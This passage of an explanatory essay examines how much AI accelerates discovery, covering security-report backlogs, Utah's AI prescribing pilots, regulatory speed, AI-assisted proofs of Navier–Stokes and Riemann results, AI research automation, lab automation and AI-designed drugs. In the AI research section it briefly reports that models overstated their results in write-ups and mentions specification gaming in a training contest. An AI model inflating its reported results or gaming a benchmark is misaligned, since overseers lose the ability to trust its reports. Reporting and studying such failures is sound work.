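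The reports have to wait for two rounds of checks. Anthropic's staff check findings before sending them out, and by October they had manually reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000. Then the maintainers, who are often volunteers, must check each report again, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. This second check can rule out many reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as minor ones.

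Organisations that control their own software have moved much faster with the same help. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Business customers used another Anthropic tool to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some open-source maintainers, however, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. AI can evidently help repair flaws as well as find them, but someone needs the time and authority to accept the repairs.

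The backlog may also be less harmful than it looks. Garrity notes that attackers have exploited almost none of these flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that people who find a new flaw usually keep it private for 90 days or until a fix is ready, which gives maintainers some protection while they work.

### An AI that writes prescriptions

In Utah, the obstacle was the law rather than the workload. Only licensed professionals may normally prescribe drugs there, but the state has waived this rule for a company called Nolla Health since October 5, 2026. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and an AI chooses among eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Prescriptions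 for the next 400 patients are reviewed weekly, after they go out, and a physician then checks at least a tenth of later prescriptions once a month.

These numbers suit a drug that can do little harm. If physicians found no serious mistake among the first 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. With acne cream, a mistake usually means red or peeling skin, so that rate is probably tolerable. It would be too high for a heart drug, so the state would need to check thousands of patients before relaxing its oversight.

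Utah had learned from a dispute over an earlier pilot, begun in December 2025, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI acted alone. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which the state had not consulted, urged the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It kept the pilot going but dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before starting its own pilot, and the board chose the physician who now oversees the reviews.

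Within ten months the state moved from renewals to new prescriptions and found a way to include its critics, which is fast for medical regulation. But both pilots cover drugs that passed their trials long ago, and the American Medical Association still opposes letting AI practise alone. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI policy office, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that Utah has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Problems like these give institutions a reason to change.

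### How fast can institutions move?

Covid vaccines are the best evidence that regulators and companies can move very fast. *Global Trends in R&D* (2021) reports that the vaccines took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorisation. The median vaccine approved in the previous five years had taken nine years and four months to develop. Companies overlapped phases that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

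The same episode comes close to a real test of what happens when discovery is instant. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Years of earlier work on related viruses helped it move that quickly. Almost everything else took eleven months, even in an emergency with nearly unlimited money, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on December 18.

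The Covid vaccine trials were quick because infection was so common. Moderna's main trial had 30,000 volunteers and needed fewer than 200 cases to show that the vaccine worked, which it collected in about four months. A trial for Alzheimer's disease could not have produced an answer in that time, however much money was spent. The speed did not last. By 2022 the gaps between ordinary drug trials had reached 32 months, partly because of disruption from the pandemic, and clinical development took ten years in 2025.

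Competition between governments puts steadier pressure on slow rules. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials and companies only have to notify the regulator, whereas American companies usually also need to file with the FDA. Teslo's industry contacts told her that Australian trials start about twice as fast. China also runs early trials faster and more cheaply, according to Swissinfo, and panellists quoted by BioWorld (2026) expect new Chinese rules to attract more foreign companies. In April 2026 the FDA announced a pilot to see how AI could speed up early trials. But companies must still satisfy the FDA to sell in America, and in 2022 it declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial had taken place only in China.

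AI could also take over much of the paperwork. It can already draft applications, pick hospitals and match patients to trials. If it removed the 20 months of gaps and halved recruitment time, it would cut about 3.7 years from the 10.5 years of development, compared with roughly five for instant discovery. But AI also makes it easy to submit more, so regulators could face a backlog like Glasswing's. If companies send them ten times as many candidates, even a faster office may fall behind.

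Some people will ignore the rules, and AI may give them more to sell. But breaking a rule removes only the delay that the rule caused. Clinics in several countries have long sold unapproved stem-cell treatments, and in 2017 doctors reported that three women had lost much of their sight after such injections at a clinic in Florida. Years of sales had not established that the treatments worked, because the clinics ran no proper trials. Someone who skipped the trial of an AI-designed drug would likewise get the drug sooner, but without the evidence a trial provides.

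### Which delays protect people?

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked for better safety data. Her requests would have looked to the company much like any other bureaucratic delay. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

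The article from the Petrie-Flom Center, by the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi, argues that regulators should state which uncertainty each requirement is supposed to resolve, and accept any evidence that resolves it. Laboratory instruments can now compare a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biologic, with the original in such detail that another trial of whether it works may add almost nothing. By contrast, when a model designs a drug for Alzheimer's disease that acts on a target nobody has tried in people, only a trial can show whether patients decline more slowly, however confident the model's predictions are.

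By this test, most of the gaps between clinical trials persist without protecting people, because companies lose much of that time to late decisions and poor preparation. The same is true of a second review that repeats the first. Following patients for side effects clearly does protect people, and so does having a maintainer check a security report, although the flaw remains unfixed during the check.

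Surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, are the hardest to judge. Measuring bone density instead of fractures could shorten osteoporosis trials by years. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept this, and blames the length on data scattered among companies, weak funding and an opaque process, none of which protected anyone. But comparing density with fractures in tens of thousands of patients was necessary, because a good result on an early measurement can mislead. The heart drugs corrected patients' rhythms but raised their death rate.

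## What have AI systems discovered by reasoning, and what has needed a laboratory?

If physical work limits how fast technology advances, AI should have achieved most in mathematics, where nobody has to build or grow anything. It should have achieved less in AI research, where people test ideas by training models, and least in biology, chemistry and materials. Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this pattern. But laboratory results take longer to appear, so part of the gap may only reflect that delay.

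### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model then took 17 hours to rewrite it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

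The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words, an average of about 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, as much as 440 people working full-time for a year. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates the cost of the computing at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

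OpenAI changed several things besides the number of agents during the attempt. It began with all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, the company moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Nobody ran 100 agents on Navier–Stokes with the same help, so it is unclear how many of the 10,000 were necessary. The company used another 170 billion tokens on the other problems, and the only success it reported among them was the frictionless fluids problem.

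OpenAI had different groups of agents try different approaches, and staff passed the best insights from each group to the others only after some time. Derex and Boyd's experiments with people support organising groups in much this way.

The agents also had a good starting point. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years on an unusual method that combines an infinite series of smooth flows into one that reaches infinite speed. Their version needed an irregular outside force, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work. So the agents spent the 88 hours on the last step, which people had not managed.

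### One mathematician and Claude

Two months later, much smaller human teams went further. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI heavily to prove that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they first calculated an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. Mathematicians had expected this approach might work, so the result is more an example of AI helping people complete a known plan than of AI finding a new one.

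On the same day, November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859 about how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach and directed the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge could not yet fully explain, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Anthropic says that Claude had earlier been asked to prove the hypothesis and could not, but found a new result about the function behind it.

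The Riemann proof suggests that good direction and a strong model can matter more than a huge team of agents. But the effort described as "one mathematician and Claude" may have involved a lot of parallel work, since the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, or nearly 300 lines a minute for six weeks. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines, and with extreme effort to 76,000.

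Teams also built on each other's results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's own timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the full proof on November 16. The proof could follow a rival's result this quickly because mathematicians can use a new idea as soon as they read it.

Few experts expected any of this. Only 35 days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as the date for solving the Riemann hypothesis. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Experts can therefore badly underestimate what more thinking will achieve in their field, which is a reason to distrust confident claims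 that no better method exists for, say, simulating chemical reactions.

### Has a theorem changed a technology?

None of these three proofs has changed any technology so far. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, so engineers have no new effect to exploit. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that people have solved the equations numerically for decades, and that the prize problem concerns theoretical properties of little practical interest. Aircraft designers struggle with the amount of computation needed to simulate turbulence, and the proofs do not reduce it.

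Proving the Riemann hypothesis changed little because mathematicians already believed it. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if a generalised form of the hypothesis is true. To find the large primes that encryption software needs, programmers have long used a version of the test that relies on random trials and is almost never wrong. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised form, so Miller's original test is now known to be always right, but programmers have no reason to switch to it.

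Other results might have more practical value. AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, and OpenAI released 706 results at once in October. The faster methods for multiplying matrices and computing Fourier transforms are among the closest to engineering, though they will save little in practice. Encryption may be affected sooner. One common form is secure only as long as nobody can quickly find the two prime factors of a large number, and nobody has proved that this is hard. An attacker who learned a fast method would need only a computer to use it. Defector reports that some of the newer codes, designed to resist quantum computers, have already turned out to be less secure than people hoped.

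More modest discoveries are already in use. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity on average. It also made one step in training the company's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Amdahl's law implies that this step had taken only about 5 percent of training time. These gains are small, but Google could use them without building anything.

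Engineers usually want a method they can adapt more than confirmation that a statement is true, so how much people learn from a proof also matters. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from how AI solved these problems. That may change as people shorten and study the proofs.

### AI research, where ideas need trying out

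Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, though most tests of new ideas use much smaller models.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose models that had never seen the paper describing it and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

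These are early results from a comparison with only one human method. The comparison also favours people, because Epoch started from a published success. Many human projects with the same aim fail, and researchers rarely publish the failures. A human team with the same instructions and budget might have fallen well short too.

Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The agents had to retrain models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users, while keeping the models about as capable. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

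Agents in both studies had a score to improve, so having a score doesn't explain the different outcomes. But the two studies compared their agents against different standards. Epoch's agents had to match a finished method that had worked well enough to publish. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with researchers' ideas, not with what the researchers might have achieved by testing and revising those ideas for months.

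Contests to train a small model as quickly as possible have had similar results. The company Prime Intellect asked agents to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting program took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but everything in their winning programs resembled ideas already in the literature. Another contest was to train a model to recognise small images. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that two earlier models gained mostly by shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable added ideas of its own to a stronger program.

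AI can do a lot of research work without inventing important methods. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tried six recent models on its own everyday work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

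The difficulty here comes from noisy results, not physical work. The proof checker Lean either accepts or rejects a mathematical proof, but a training experiment gives a number that varies from run to run, so the testers in the image contest ran each program 200 times to measure progress. Prime Intellect found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Laboratory fields have both noisy results and physical delays, so it is hard to tell how much each holds AI back.

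Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Chemists can test whether a molecule kills a bacterium, but only after someone has made the molecule.

### AI in charge of experiments

One of the few randomised studies of AI advice in a laboratory found little benefit. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt standard biology tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, such as growing cells. This fits Collins's view that people learn practical skills mainly from practice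 and from each other, but the study tested beginners, and models have improved since.

In a study published in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design experiments on making proteins without living cells. An automated laboratory with skilled staff carried them out, testing more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The cost of a gram of protein fell to $422, 40 percent less than the previous best of $698, which human researchers had published in 2025.

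GPT-5 broke that record after three rounds, which took two months. The mixtures need only hours to react, so most of the three weeks per round presumably went on supplies, preparation and scheduling, and very little on thinking. Better organisation might therefore have saved more time than a better model. The study used only one protein. OpenAI also did not compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program running the same robots, so some of the improvement may have come simply from making so many attempts.

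In an earlier study with the startup Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method of copying DNA in bacteria, and people carried them out. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method. Each test still took at least a day because the bacteria had to grow overnight.

AI can reach a hypothesis much sooner than a laboratory can establish it. In early 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. Within two days its top suggestion was that the DNA uses tails from many kinds of virus. Penadés and his colleagues had spent about a decade reaching the same conclusion, which was still unpublished. But the system had access to an earlier paper of theirs that contained an important part of the answer. It also did no experiments,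 so its two days can be compared only with the time the team spent thinking of the idea, not with the years it spent on experiments.

### Fewer molecules to make

So far, AI has most clearly reduced laboratory work by cutting the number of molecules that have to be tested. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported using AI to design antibodies, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 52 targets. It made at most 20 designs for each target, and 16 percent attached as intended, compared with about 0.1 percent for earlier computer methods. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test an average of about six designs for each success, instead of 1,000. The work took less than two weeks from design to laboratory result.

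Some targets must be much harder for Chai Discovery's model than others. If every design had the average 16 percent chance of success, independent of the other designs, 20 designs would produce at least one success for 97 percent of targets. Chai Discovery succeeded with only half of them. Making more designs of the same kind may not help much with the harder targets.

Making the molecules can also be the bottleneck. In August 2025 James Collins, a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues described using AI to generate more than 36 million possible antibiotics. They asked chemical suppliers to make 80 of the candidates against gonorrhoea, but the suppliers could make only two, one of which worked well. Across the whole project, the team obtained 24 compounds, seven of which killed bacteria. That is a high success rate, but generating another 36 million candidates would not have improved the suppliers'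 ability to make them. An AI that understood chemical synthesis better might help more by proposing molecules that are easier to make.

### Materials that may not be new

Claims about new materials have been more disputed. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that should be stable. Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

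The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix powders, heat them and examine the results with X-rays. Software chooses the recipes, drawing partly on published ones, and revises them after failures. The team originally reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. Of the 355 recipes it tried, 37 percent produced their targets. The study had no comparison group of human chemists.

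Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which two elements share the same places in the crystal at random, as happens in many materials. The predictions had assumed that each element had its own fixed places. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley team, accepted that people could analyse the X-ray patterns more carefully, but maintained that the laboratory had done what it set out to do.

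In this case, the physical work was quick and the weak step was interpreting the results. The critics found the problem using only the published data and a better knowledge of crystals. A more capable AI might have noticed it too. The same error appeared again in 2025, when Microsoft's MatterGen designed a material to have a chosen stiffness. The sample's stiffness came within 20 percent of the target, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt showed that the material matched a compound that was first described in 1972 and was already in the system's training data.

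The figures from one study of AI in materials research are not evidence, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in November 2024 that a large company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents.

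### Drugs in patients

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the best tests of AI in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising but uncertain, because the groups are small and their ranges of uncertainty overlap.

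Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to choosing the molecule, which it did in February 2021. It announced the trial results 45 months later, in November 2024. The work after that choice took 71 percent of the total time, and the first 18 months also included some laboratory work. Insilico says companies usually take two and a half to four years to choose a molecule. On those figures, AI made the first stage 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast, but the whole project only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

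AI could help more by choosing drugs that succeed more often. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passed phase I, far above the usual rate of about half. In phase II, four of ten passed, which is at the top of the usual range of 25 to 40 percent, but with so few drugs the true rate for AI could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. AI may be good at designing safe molecules but not yet much better than people at predicting which ones will cure a disease.

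Drugs discovered with the help of computers have had mixed results in patients. The company Recursion used software to compare images of diseased and healthy cells, and found a possible treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. It dropped the drug in May 2025, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit in patients. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, was designed using physics simulations to predict how strongly candidate molecules would attach to their target. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in two phase III trials, which took roughly two years.

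### Is the comparison fair?

Few laboratory studies report how much of their time went on physical work, but their dates allow rough estimates.

| Project | Total time | Share spent on physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | 4 days | None |
| Cheaper protein, up to the record | 2 months | Nearly all, including logistics |
| A-Lab's compounds | 17 days | Nearly all |
| Rentosertib, up to the trial results | 63 months | At least 71% |

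AI's gains tend to shrink as physical work grows, but antibody design is an important exception. Antibodies still have to be tested in a laboratory, yet better designs cut the number of tests more than a hundredfold. AI seems to help least when a single test takes months or years, since even a perfect drug has to go through a clinical trial.

The comparison is unfair to laboratory work in one respect, because the laboratory results came from older AI. The mathematical proofs came from models of late 2026, whereas Insilico designed rentosertib before ChatGPT existed, and the protein study used a model from August 2025. When OpenAI published that study, no language model had solved even a moderately famous open problem in mathematics. The first such solution came in May 2026, according to Understanding AI. The gap between mathematical and laboratory results is therefore much smaller among models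 of the same age.

If the best models of November 2026 instantly designed a new lung drug and it moved at rentosertib's pace, results from the same kind of trial would arrive in about August 2030. Patients would wait nearly four years to learn whether the drug worked. The lack of such results today is therefore not evidence that current AI designs drugs badly.
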